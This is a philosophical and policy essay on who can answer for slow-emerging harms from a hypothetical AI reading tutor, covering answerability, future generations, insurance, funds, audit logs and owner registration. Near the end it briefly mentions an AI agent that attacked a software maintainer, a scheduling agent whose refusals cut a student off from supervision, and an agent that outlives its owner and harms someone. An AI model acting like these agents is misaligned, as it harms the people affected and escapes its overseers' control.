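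Goetze explains these cases by moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and that of someone or something else begins. Engineers are entangled with a learning system because they choose its training data, set its goals and decide when its training is complete. When the system causes harm, they should apologise, explain what happened, correct the system and review how they built it. The closer the connection to a person's identity, the stronger their reasons to respond. A parent may be obliged to respond, whereas a citizen of a country that has committed war crimes has only some reason to.

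This account is attractive because it relies on something people already do. Goetze complains that professional codes assign responsibility to engineers because they are well placed to act, without showing why the harm is theirs to answer for. Entanglement also relaxes the condition that a party must have had a part in the outcome. For example, an official who joined the regulator in 2040 might have reason to apologise for the 2027 approval and explain it.

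It is less clear that identity should matter so much. Suppose the lead designer left computing in 2031 to keep bees, while a colleague who had made the same decisions stayed in the profession. The designer's work on the tutor may now matter little to who she is, but she hardly owes the former pupils less of an explanation than her colleague does. Goetze could say that she is entangled with her past self, as the lorry driver is. In that case, what she did in 2027 seems to explain her duty better than her present identity does. Neither she nor her colleague can do much to repair the harm, however strongly they feel they should.

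### Organisations and new practices

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a manslaughter prosecution collapsed because no sufficiently senior individual was guilty enough for the court to convict the company. Pettit discusses the disaster in arguing that an organisation can be responsible for more than its members are.

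The philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it takes. A company with working procedures can meet all three conditions. Pettit's best reason for holding the company responsible as a whole is that people could otherwise organise their business so that no one was ever held responsible for serious harm.

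This works only where there is an organisation. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* describes a hypothetical AI system built by people working on separate parts of a project in a garage incubator, who never form a group that can act as one. The 400 schools are in much the same position, since they bought the same product but never decided anything together. The vendor was an organisation, but it no longer exists.

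The regulator is the best remaining candidate. It can speak for its 2027 decision even if every official who took part has left, provided it still has the file. The argument that it is answerable is strongest if one combines List and Pettit's account of organisations with Kiener's two clauses. The regulator contributed by approving the tutor, had an obligation to guard against harm to pupils, and owes an answer even though it was not at fault. This is probably the most convincing case that someone is answerable in 2042. It doesn't show that someone is *always* answerable, because there might have been no regulator, or the government might have abolished it in 2035.

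The philosopher Daniel Tigard is more optimistic. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to accommodate new technologies, and in a separate article he explores how far people could extend their responsibility practices to machines. The DES cases support the idea that responsibility can adapt, but the new rules helped only because some manufacturers had survived. Even if Parliament rewrote every rule on responsibility in 2042, there would be no vendor to apply the new rules to.

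### Would a gap be bad?

If nobody can give the former pupils a full answer, that may or may not be a serious problem. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily one.

The demand for a responsible person has an obvious basis in war, but no equally familiar principle supports it for reading lessons. As Robillard (2017) describes it in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong*, the argument against autonomous weapons starts from the premise that waging war ethically requires being able to hold someone justly responsible for the harm.

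In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs challenges people who worry about these gaps to explain more fully when they occur and why they matter. He counts a case as a gap only if nobody is responsible because the system is autonomous, so the tutor case, where the causes are ignorance and the passage of time, doesn't qualify. He also points out that the law can justify sanctions by their future benefits, without claiming that anyone deserves them, which is a good reply to the fear that public trust in the law will collapse if nobody is to blame. But a court still needs someone to sanction, and as *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* notes, there may be gaps in answerability even if the gaps in blame turn out not to exist.

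John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he discusses choices in which every option sacrifices something important, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator. The person who decides may carry the burden of that choice for life. A machine could make some of these choices and spare people that burden, but only if society accepts that no one is fully responsible for them.

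The relief to the doctor is real, but the family of the patient who died may still want to know why the machine favoured the other patient, and somebody chose how it weighs age against chances of recovery. Danaher's argument also doesn't obviously apply to the tutor, because nobody in 2027 knew there was a sacrifice to make. It would apply if someone had warned the vendor of a one-in-ten risk to study habits, but then seven-year-olds would have borne the risk so that adults could avoid a hard decision.

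In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) doubts that practices of blame are worth protecting. Gogoshin surveys the purposes philosophers have given for these practices: deterring wrongdoing, making people more sensitive to moral reasons, registering a protest, helping to settle new norms, and giving wrongdoers what they deserve. Gogoshin rejects the last purpose and cites evidence that blaming people can do harm. On this view, the purposes worth keeping do not depend on blame, and AI does not threaten them.

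The former pupils are not looking for a culprit, so someone who agrees with Gogoshin can still take their side. In the *Post-Responsibility Era* essay, Kiener suggests that in some areas people might do better to overcome the desire to blame. Losing answerability troubles him more, because people would lose a conversation in which they explain themselves to one another as equals.

### What needs a person and what needs only an institution

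If no one answers, the former pupils may get no explanation or repair, developers have less reason to take care, and society may fail to learn from what happened. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* proposes calling on someone to fill a gap only when, among other conditions, nothing else would achieve the good at stake. By that standard, fewer of these goods require a responsible person than one might expect.

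Repairing harm often doesn't require someone to answer for it. Since 1974 New Zealand has run a public scheme that compensates people for accidental injuries regardless of fault. A similar fund could pay for courses in independent study, whether or not anyone from the vendor was still alive, but it could not meaningfully apologise on the vendor's behalf.

People may even learn more from a failure when no one is being blamed for it. Under international rules, air accident investigators aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, which gives pilots and engineers less reason to keep quiet. An education inquiry could work the same way. It would need surviving records and would benefit from the designer's testimony, but she could give that as a witness.

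Deterrence requires more than a fund paid for by taxpayers, which gives a vendor no reason to be careful. Someone who makes decisions about the product must expect to face consequences for them, whether or not they deserve blame. No threat could have made the vendor avoid a harm that nobody knew about, but a vendor that expected questions in fifteen years might have paid researchers to follow the pupils after they left school.

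Part of the explanation also has to come from someone who took part. Investigators with good records could say whether the early hints were a reasonable choice by the standards of 2027, but, like the university institute with the archive, they would have no conduct of their own to defend. The designer can answer for her decisions, and the regulator can answer for its approval. If a fund and an inquiry handle the rest, the committee need only question a retired engineer for an afternoon about choices she made.

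## Whether people not yet born can demand an answer

An afternoon with the designer helps the former pupils only if they are entitled to her answers. Step 2 of the argument assumes that the people harmed are entitled to answers. The pupils' claim looks secure, since they were already at school when the tutor arrived. But the harm may also reach their children. Suppose people who never learned to study alone cannot teach their children to do it, and a former pupil's daughter, born in 2045, grows up with the same weakness. In 2065 she asks why she has it. The people who built the tutor never dealt with her, and some died before she was born.

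### Jonas and the reach of technology

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that older ethics had little to offer people in her position. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany alone, according to Chacón Aguirre's *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age* (2023). Jonas had set out much of its argument in the essay *Technology and Responsibility* (1973).

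He argues that for most of history, people could assume the effects of their actions would stay close to them in space and time. A rule like "love thy neighbour" concerns people who are alive together. A good person dealt well with the situation in front of her and left the distant consequences to chance or providence. Nobody held her responsible for the later, unintended effects of a "well-intentioned, well-considered, and well-performed act", a description that fits the tutor almost exactly.

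Jonas thinks modern technology has made this attitude untenable. Its effects can last for generations and may be impossible to undo. They also add up, so later people face circumstances that past experience has not prepared them for. People learn how to do new things faster than they learn what the consequences will be. Jonas concludes that responsibility has to reach as far into the future as power does. People must find out what they can about remote effects and, because they will never find out enough, treat their ignorance as a reason for restraint.

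Jonas does not think that Kant's ethics can establish this duty. Kant asks whether a person can will the principle of her action as a universal law without contradicting herself, and Jonas sees no contradiction in willing that people live well now even if this leads to humanity's extinction later. He therefore proposes a new imperative, which forbids any action whose effects would threaten "the permanence of genuine human life". He addresses it to governments more than to individuals, because only collective action has effects on that scale.

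Future people can do nothing for those alive now, so the duty to them cannot depend on getting anything in return. Jonas models it on a parent's responsibility for a newborn, who has nothing to offer and whose need is obvious to anyone who looks. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021), a reconstruction of his argument, objects that some people might look at a newborn and feel no responsibility. But such a person would still do wrong by leaving the child to starve, so the example can support a duty that expects no return even if Jonas is wrong about how people come to recognise it.

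Jonas's theory presents a different difficulty for the daughter, because it protects the existence of people like her without giving any of them a right to an explanation. According to *Responsibility to Others in the Future*, he holds that the present generation is responsible to the "Idea of Man" and not to particular future people. He wants there always to be human beings capable of responsibility. The daughter exists and is capable of it, so his imperative seems to be satisfied in her case however badly she studies. Jonas did see her problem, observing in the 1973 essay that the unborn have no lobby, and that when they are able to complain, "we, the culprits, will no longer be there".

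Jonas also argues that when forecasts disagree about where a technology will lead, people should heed the forecasts of catastrophe. He considers the mere possibility of the worst outcome reason enough to do so. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, contrasts this rule with the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which governments take provisional measures and adjust them as scientists learn more.

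The usual objection is that such a rule can forbid nearly anything. A new vaccine might conceivably cause infertility that appears only after thirty years. Withholding it might conceivably let a disease wipe out humanity. The rule counts against both giving the vaccine and withholding it, but a government has to do one or the other.

Jonas can reply that he meant the rule for a narrow class of risks. In a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he forbids gambling with the existence or essence of humanity as a whole. The rule would then not apply to most decisions, though this doesn't help with the vaccine. What counts as humanity's essence is also unclear. In 1973 Jonas asked whether society should give schoolchildren drugs to make them want to learn, and he feared that shortcuts of this kind would erode people's dignity. A follower of his might say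 the same of a tutor that gives hints before a child has had time to struggle. If humanity's essence includes struggling with a difficult page, the rule forbids much more than a narrow class of risks.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Jonas asks what people owe to the future in general, while Parfit raised a problem about what they owe to any particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains this problem at length. The following example adapts one of Parfit's.

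In 2030 a government must decide whether to ration the country's groundwater or drain it to grow cheap food. If it drains the water, people will live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. In 2250 a woman called Anna is short of water but glad to be alive. Her life rates 40 on a scale where 0 is barely worth living and 100 is excellent.

If the government had rationed the water, people would have farmed in different places, taken other jobs and met other partners. Even couples who met anyway would have conceived their children at different moments, from a different egg and sperm. After 220 years, hardly any of the same people would exist. Anna would never have been born, and the country would have had someone like Ben instead.

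| Policy in 2030 | Who is alive in 2250 | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| Drain the water | Anna | 40 |
| Ration the water | Ben | 80 |

If the government drains the water, Ben never exists, so he cannot complain. Anna does exist, but she cannot say that rationing would have made her life better, because under rationing she would never have existed. Many people believe that, in Parfit's words, "what is bad must be bad for someone". If they are right, and nobody else is worse off, the government does nothing wrong. The philosopher David Boonin is willing to accept conclusions of this sort, but most philosophers are not.

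One response is to compare the two futures without asking who is in them. A future in which people have a well-being level of 80 is better than one in which the same number have a level of 40, so the government should have rationed. A well-known objection to such impersonal principles is that if only total well-being matters, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

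They also leave Anna without a claim of her own. She can say that the government acted wrongly, as a historian in another country could, but she can't say that it wronged her. Step 2 would therefore be false in her case. Some accountability could remain, because Bovens's definition doesn't require the forum to consist of victims. If the state still existed in 2250, its parliament could demand an account of the policy simply because the policy was wrong.

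Other philosophers argue that the government did wrong Anna. James Woodward describes a ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith an airline ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated his rights. Similarly, if everyone has a right to enough water, Anna can complain that the government ensured she would not have enough, even though she has gained overall.

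Parfit doubted that rights would help if people like Anna do not regret what the government did. Perhaps we should treat her as having waived the right, much as surgeons assume an unconscious patient would consent to an urgent operation. That reply is fairly good if Anna wants compensation, but weaker if she wants an explanation. A woman whose mother had her at fourteen may be glad to be alive and still ask why her mother didn't wait.

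A third approach changes the definition of harm. In Seana Shiffrin's example, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift, and it hits you on the head. You are better off overall, but the blow still harmed you. On a threshold version of this idea, bringing a person into existence harms them if their quality of life is below some normal level. If that level is 50, the government harmed Anna, and she can ask it why. If the water had lasted a little longer and her quality of life had been 55, she would have no complaint, although Ben would still have had 80. It's hard to see why her complaint should depend on whether someone sets the level at 50 or 60.

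None of this applies to the former pupils. A child who was seven in 2027 was already alive when the schools adopted the tutor. Without it, she would have been the same person, with a lower reading score and probably better study habits, so she can say, in the ordinary sense, that it left her worse off in one respect.

Her younger sister was born in 2028 and began using the tutor at five. Its arrival in 2027 slightly changed her parents' evenings, which was probably enough to change which child they conceived. She therefore can't say she would have been better off if the school had never bought it, but she can say the school should have stopped using it by 2033, when she already existed. The non-identity problem applies only to decisions made before a person's conception, so anyone who could have prevented the harm afterwards still has to explain why they did not.

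The daughter born in 2045 is in Anna's position with respect to the tutor's design. Her parents might have met at a university that one of them entered thanks to a good reading score. Her life is presumably good, so a threshold account would probably give her no claim, but a right to be taught how to learn would give her one. She also has a simpler complaint that avoids the problem. If the education ministry offered no help to the children of former pupils after the research came out in 2042, it failed her while she was alive.

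### Leaving the cost to the next generation

A claim is of limited use to people who cannot press it, and Gardiner explains in *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* why future people often cannot. He imagines a series of generations that do not overlap, each caring only about what happens in its own lifetime. Some goods are front-loaded, meaning the generation that produces them gets the benefits and later generations bear the burdens. Back-loaded goods burden the generation that produces them and benefit later ones. In this scenario, each generation will produce too many front-loaded goods and too few back-loaded ones.

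He calls this intergenerational buck-passing. The next generation cannot punish the last one, and it has the same incentive to pass burdens on. As these burdens accumulate, a generation may eventually inherit problems so serious that it feels entitled, in self-defence, to impose burdens on its successors that it would otherwise consider unacceptable.

Rules that look fair to the future can still allow this. In a chapter of the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice*, Gardiner discusses the International Atomic Energy Agency's principle that nuclear waste must not affect the health of future generations more than would be acceptable today. People today accept some risk because they get electricity in exchange, but their descendants mostly get only the risk. Gardiner compares this to a man away on business who learns that his office is on fire and begs a colleague to run in and rescue a signed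 photograph of him with David Beckham. When the colleague refuses, the man protests that he would have taken the risk himself.

The tutor is an impure example of buck-passing because the pupils got part of the benefit by learning to read better. Real generations also overlap. Many of the adults who chose the tutor will be alive in 2042, when the former pupils can vote, sit in parliament and decide how generous pensions should be. *Why We Need Future Generations* defends a form of direct reciprocity between generations, against the common view that future people cannot affect those alive now. The daughter has much less power over the people of 2027, because most of those who made the decisions will be dead or very old by 2065.

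Gardiner's model does not refute step 2, because people who cannot punish a wrong may still have a complaint about it. It bears mainly on step 4, because it explains why nobody may have arranged for a party to be available when the complaint arrives. Gardiner puts much of the blame on institutions. He thinks many people care about their successors, but that markets and governments facing elections every three to five years do not reflect that concern. If so, new institutions, such as commissioners for future generations, could make a difference.

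Germany added responsibility for future generations to its constitution in 1994. In 2021, as Chacón Aguirre reports, its Federal Constitutional Court ruled against a climate law, objecting that it left too much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030. But the people who brought the case were alive, many of them young, and they relied on their own rights. The court said explicitly that people not yet born have no such rights to assert.

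### Judging 2027 by later standards

It would be unfair to blame the designer for not knowing in 2027 what researchers discovered in 2042. Changes in values are harder to deal with. Suppose that in 2027 hardly anyone thought it wrong to give children a teaching machine that nobody had tested for ten years, but that by 2065 most people think it plainly wrong, just as they think it wrong to sell an untested drug.

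The philosopher Gideon Rosen discusses a more extreme case in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), that of a slaveholder in ancient Hittite society, where everybody takes slavery for granted. Slavery was as wrong then as it is now, but Rosen thinks it would be a mistake to blame the slaveholder if he was as thoughtful as anyone could reasonably expect and still had no idea that slavery was wrong.

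Rosen's general argument is that ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for it, and they are to blame for it only if they culpably failed to inquire earlier. If they didn't know then that they ought to inquire, that failure is excused too, unless they were to blame for that earlier ignorance. The regress ends only with someone who knowingly did wrong. Since it is hard to tell from outside whether anyone did, Rosen concludes that we can rarely be confident that a wrongdoer deserves blame.

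Jonas takes nearly the opposite view, that ignorance is no longer an excuse. He thinks people with great power have a duty to inquire into its effects, whether or not they have noticed that duty. In the tutor case, an inquiry in 2027 would have found nothing, because the effect was still undetectable. But the vendor could have known that nobody had ever followed the users of such a machine into adulthood. Jonas thinks recognising this kind of ignorance is part of the duty.

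A duty to keep looking for a product's effects is more reasonable than a duty to hold back whenever fifteen years of evidence are lacking, which would have prevented schools from ever adopting the pocket calculator. Researchers had been following groups of children into adulthood for decades before 2027, so the idea was familiar at the time, and a product used by 200,000 children seems important enough to justify the expense. On this view, the former pupils can criticise the vendor without relying on later standards. Rosen could answer that the vendor still deserves no blame if it sincerely never realised it had such a duty.

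He may well be right, but his argument concerns only blame. The daughter can still ask why nobody followed the pupils. "It never occurred to us, and no one else did it either" would be an informative reply, and it might persuade her generation to look for what it takes for granted. She can also judge the vendor's actions wrong by her own standards without condemning the people responsible for them. If she wants someone to acknowledge the wrong, that person will have to be alive in 2065.

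### Answering for predecessors

The Australian philosopher Janna Thompson argued that the living can owe something for what the dead did. Her main example in *Taking Responsibility for the Past* (2002) is the treaty. A state that signs a treaty today expects its citizens' grandchildren to keep it, which is fair only if its present citizens accept that their own grandparents' treaties bind them. So a citizen born long after her state broke a treaty with an indigenous people may have to help repair the damage even though she is not to blame for it, just as she helps repay the national debt.

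States and companies sometimes account for old wrongs. In 2000 the German state and German companies set up a foundation with ten billion marks, half from each side, mainly to pay people whom the Nazis had used as forced labour. More than half a century had passed, and some of the contributing companies were founded after the war. In 2012 the head of Grünenthal, the company that developed thalidomide, apologised for its long silence towards the victims. But the company maintained that it had tested the drug by the standards of the time, and many victims thought the apology was far too little.

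A successor's apology can therefore be real and still leave out what the victims most want to hear. A successor can open the archives, pay compensation and admit that its predecessor did wrong, but it cannot supply reasons that nobody wrote down. Grünenthal could at least speak as the same company. A regulator could likewise speak as the same body about its 2027 approval, but Thompson's argument is less helpful if no lasting body was involved. Gräb-Schmidt, Menga and Schlenker (2023) point out in *Rethinking Responsibility* that some past injustices leave a debt that belongs neither to a specific past culprit nor to any single present agent.

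The non-identity problem also arises when the victims have died. Without American slavery, the descendants of enslaved people would almost certainly never have been born, so it is hard to argue that slavery made them worse off. The philosopher Andrew Cohen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks how anyone can claim compensation for a wrong that was "a condition of her existence". Thompson treats such claims as a matter of inheritance. If someone owed your grandmother money and never paid, you may be entitled to it as her heir, whether or not you would have existed if they had paid on time.

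The daughter could use the same idea. If her father was entitled to an explanation in 2042 and never got one, she might ask for it in his place. Heirs more often inherit money than a claim to an explanation, but families do campaign for decades to find out how a relative died, and few people tell them that the death ended any claim to an answer.

She would still need someone to ask. Suppose that when the vendor went into liquidation in 2034, a competitor bought the tutor's software and brand but did not take on the vendor's debts. In law the competitor may owe her nothing. But Thompson's reasoning suggests that if the competitor advertises that it has been helping children to read since 2027, it has little ground for refusing questions about what happened that year.

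## Ways to give someone a lasting duty to answer

The daughter shouldn't have to depend on what a competitor happens to put in its advertisements. A legislature could have decided in 2027 who would answer for the tutor and how that party would keep the means to do so. The obvious law, making the vendor liable for any harm its product caused, however late the harm appeared, would probably have changed the vendor's behaviour very little.

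### Why a distant bill deters so little

Suppose a vendor believes that its product will do $100 million of harm in 20 years, and that a $5 million precaution would prevent it. A company that expects to earn 8 per cent a year on its money treats $100 million in 20 years as equivalent to about $21.5 million today. If there is an even chance that the company will last that long, and a 30 per cent chance that anyone will then trace the harm to it, the threat weighs:

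$100 million ÷ 1.08²⁰ × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ $3.2 million

The precaution costs more than that, so a vendor that cares only about money will not buy it, even if it already knows about the harm. A vendor that sees only a one-in-ten chance of the harm has an expected loss of $320,000, which would not pay for much research into whether the danger is real.

The figure would double to $6.4 million if the company were certain to survive, and rise to $21.5 million if it were also certain to be found out. It could then rise further only if the payment were made earlier.

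A company whose possible liabilities far exceed its assets can ignore any liability beyond what it owns. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem among the young companies that sell AI legal advice, which also limit their liability by contract. By contrast, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) note that BP could pay full compensation for its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico only because it was so rich.

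Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argue in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* that a long delay between exposure and disease also gives companies time and many ways to avoid paying, such as moving dangerous work into separate small firms. They link changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s to the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries. This evidence is only suggestive, because small firms could have entered those industries for other reasons.

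*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states with different laws on hazardous waste and finds that strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe. Small firms were partly protected from liability because they had less to lose.

### Insurance paid for in advance

Compulsory insurance makes the vendor pay a premium now instead of damages later. An insurer that earns 4 per cent a year on its investments and estimates a 30 per cent chance of paying out $100 million in 20 years needs about $13.7 million now to cover the expected payout. The vendor's calculation came to $3.2 million, about a quarter of that. If the insurer would waive most of the premium in return for the $5 million precaution, the vendor has a good reason to take the precaution.

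Similarly, from 2001 Texas required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage they could not afford to cover themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that environmental outcomes improved substantially among small firms. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), large drillers hardly changed, while small ones broke fewer water-protection rules and those with the worst records left the market.

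Water pollution from a well usually shows up soon enough for an insurer to raise the price. Insurance is less effective at discouraging slow harm, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours insurance as a form of regulation, which makes his doubts more credible. A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears, has no effect once the customer has gone into liquidation. Insurers cannot raise a careless firm's premiums if its claims arrive decades later. Underwriters may also charge too little to win business and leave the claims to their successors. Trout also finds that insurers can price risks they know to be uncertain but struggle with risks nobody has thought of. The tutor's effect on study habits was such a risk in 2027.

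Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the tutor's cover would have ended in 2034 with the vendor's last premium. The former pupils would need a policy that covered harm from lessons given between 2027 and 2034, no matter when they claimed. Insurers sold many such policies in the middle of the twentieth century and came to regret it because of asbestos claims.

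According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most AI risk in 2026 falls under insurance policies that do not mention AI, and insurers have begun to exclude it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes part of the confusion over coverage to causation. An invented legal citation looks like professional negligence and a tampered data source looks like a cyber attack, so they fall under different kinds of policy. Weakened study habits don't obviously fall under any. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI insurance will mature as cyber insurance did, with premiums tied to safety practices. For a harm like the tutor's, though, loss data on a product released in 2027 would not start to arrive until 2042.

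Insurance mostly settles what *Acting with AI* (2026) calls the question of who pays, and leaves open who is responsible and why. It can even make an explanation harder to get. Trout points out that a firm can reduce its liability without reducing harm by destroying the evidence of its negligence, and that insurers sometimes help clients with such tactics. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers make a detailed forensic report a condition of settling any major claim. That condition would give the former pupils some explanation along with the money, which might otherwise come only with a confidentiality agreement.

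### Funds that outlast their contributors

A fund can pay after the company that caused the harm has closed, if others are still contributing to it or the money has already been set aside. The American nuclear industry relies on other contributors. Each plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance, and the whole pool now exceeds $16 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Most of that money would be collected only after an accident that exhausted the private insurance, when the owners of all the reactors would have to contribute. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the limit at $24.7 million per reactor per year, or about $2.3 billion a year from 95 reactors. No accident has yet exhausted the private insurance, so this part of the scheme is untested.

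Forty vendors of learning software could form a similar pool, but software companies, unlike reactors, are numerous, unlicensed and often short-lived. If half the vendors had closed by 2042, either the rest would each have to pay twice as much or the former pupils would receive only half the compensation.

Asbestos trusts hold money that bankrupt companies handed over. The manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and its trust opened in 1988 for people already ill and those who would fall ill later. The trust soon ran short of cash and has since paid only a small fraction of what it judges each claim to be worth, at times about 5 per cent. By 2010 some 60 such trusts had paid about 3.3 million claims, worth $17.5 billion in total. The trusts had money to pay claims because the companies, unlike the tutor's vendor, were still trading when the harm appeared.

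The American scheme for vaccine injuries is funded at the time of sale by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Since 1988 it has paid out more than $5 billion without requiring proof that a manufacturer was at fault. For injuries on an official list, the vaccine is presumed to be the cause if symptoms began within a set period. A levy on each copy of the tutor would work the same way, and the vendor's creditors could not take the money.

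The scheme's time limits are less generous. A person must normally claim within three years of the first symptom, even if nobody knows what it means. In 1997 Melissa Cloer, a doctor, noticed the first signs of what turned out to be multiple sclerosis. She learned of a suspected link with a vaccine in 2004 and claimed in 2005. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that she was too late. When officials add an injury to the list, people get two more years to claim, but only for injuries from the previous eight years. Under that rule, a listing in 2042 would cover only injuries since 2034, the year the vendor closed.

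Setting the right amount for a bond is also hard, even when everyone expects the harm. Every oil well needs plugging eventually, and American states make drillers post bonds to pay for it. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states the required bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that, by the states' own data, plugging and cleaning up the wells would cost $151.3 billion if the job fell to government. Old wells also tend to pass to smaller and smaller companies. In Texas the number of wells with no solvent owner rose by 37 per cent in a year, to more than 12,000 in April 2026, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* describes a legal arms race in which companies try to dodge,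 delay or abandon such duties. A regulator setting a bond for the tutor in 2027 would have had far less information on which to base the amount.

One rule from the oil industry would suit software well. Oil & Gas Journal's *When wells go idle* describes "boomerang liability", under which earlier owners must pay to dismantle wells if later owners go bankrupt, so sellers have a reason to care who buys. A similar rule for AI products could also bind buyers, so that the competitor that bought the tutor's software and brand in 2034 would take on the duty to answer for it.

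### Records that someone else keeps

Money alone does not give anyone an explanation, and by 2042 the vendor's files are gone. The vendor could have deposited a copy with a national archive in 2027. If 200,000 pupils took 150 lessons a year for seven years, and each lesson produced 20 kilobytes of text, the logs would fill about 4.2 terabytes. Storing them would cost roughly $1,000 a year at ordinary cloud prices.

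Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the logs record how individual children struggled with reading, and European data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. The archive could keep a sample of the logs with code numbers in place of names, and a different body could hold the key that links the two.

Logs also leave out reasons. Baum and colleagues propose that whoever deploys an AI agent should write down beforehand its purposes, its limits and the considerations it should weigh, and later check its conduct against them. In one of their examples, a secretary agent declines low-priority meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal looks sensible, but together they cut a student off from supervision, and only someone who reviews the whole pattern will notice. A vendor that had worked this way would have left a dated note on why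 it chose early hints. An archive could add a recorded interview with the lead designer, so that her reasons would still be available after her death. Baum and colleagues add that people can contest a decision only if they have recognised standing and resources. The former pupils would therefore need a right to see the archive, and somebody with the money and training to read it.

A company that expects questions may also falsify its records. *AUDITA* is a design for records that no single party can rewrite. Each agent signs its messages with a secret key and lists the earlier messages it acted on. At regular intervals the system computes a short code from the whole batch of messages and publishes it. Altering a message later changes the code, and the vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the original code.

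After an accident, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome and grades the rest by a formula:

ρ = 1 ÷ (|X| + |W|)

X is a smallest set of messages that would have to change to prevent the harm, and W is the set of other messages that the test holds fixed. If one command alone made a robot arm hit a worker, its author gets a ρ of 1. If two commands were each enough to cause the injury, both would have to change, and each author gets ½. The system then reruns the incident with those messages changed to check that the harm disappears.

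In tests with language models solving arithmetic problems, the system's average error in assigning responsibility was about 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a language model that just read the log and named a culprit. In 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was to blame, the system never assigned blame, while the language models always did. These are good results, but they come entirely from simulations, and exact checks require a system that investigators can rerun under identical conditions.

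AUDITA does not cover the tutor because it excludes harms that build up without a definite moment of occurrence. Even a version that covered slow harm would convict only an agent that had broken a registered duty, and no one in 2027 had registered a duty to protect study habits. Investigators could rerun the tutor with slower hints, but they could not observe how the same children would have developed with them.

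### Studies that begin on the day of release

A long-term study shortens the delay before people discover the harm, so more of the parties can still answer for it. In a close precedent from medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that makers of gene therapies that permanently alter patients' DNA monitor those patients for up to 15 years, the time the tutor's harm took to appear. In 2024 it required a warning on a group of such treatments for blood cancers, after trials and doctors' reports revealed new cancers in some treated patients.

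A study of the tutor would not have to be very large. Suppose 60 per cent of ordinary pupils can finish a hard chapter unaided at a given age, but only 50 per cent of the tutor's pupils can. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If half drop out over 15 years, researchers would have to recruit 1,600 in all. Five rounds of tests at $500 per person per round would cost at most $4 million, or $20 for each of the 200,000 pupils who used the tutor.

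The vendor has little reason, by its own calculation, to spend that much, so a law would have to require it. The money should go into a trust when the tutor is released, because a study that depended on annual payments would have stopped in 2034. Some schools would also have to go without the tutor for years to provide a comparison. Their pupils would read less well as a result, and someone should have to justify that to the parents.

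If the researchers had tested pupils every three years, they might have noticed the weakness in 2033, when the first seven-year-olds were thirteen and getting longer homework. The vendor still existed then, and the schools could have switched the tutor off for younger children. But if the effect emerged only at university, the researchers would have found it no earlier than everyone else did, in 2042. A study can also show only what happened to the pupils, not why anyone chose early hints.

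### Owners who have to renew

AI agents can keep running after people stop paying attention to them. A registration that expires unless a named owner renews it would help. American aircraft registrations, for example, lapse after seven years unless renewed. If such a rule had covered the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer, the agent could have run lawfully only under the name of someone the maintainer could contact.

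Expiry dates would give the tutor's schools and regulator a set time to ask for new evidence, say every three years. In 2030, they might have asked how pupils worked without the tutor. Renewal stops future harm but does nothing about lessons already given. An abrupt expiry can also do damage if hospitals or courts rely on an agent, so a sensible rule would first transfer the agent to a temporary custodian.

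A named owner can answer for a system only while that owner exists. The tutor had one until 2034. The rule would have to bar a company from dissolving until it had named a successor and handed over its files, and it would have to cover cases where nobody wants the job. Without a public body as the last resort, liquidators would ignore the rule or pay a shell company to become the named owner.

### Could the system answer for itself?

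*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. A rule about named owners cannot help if no owner is left or the owner is hiding behind anonymous companies.

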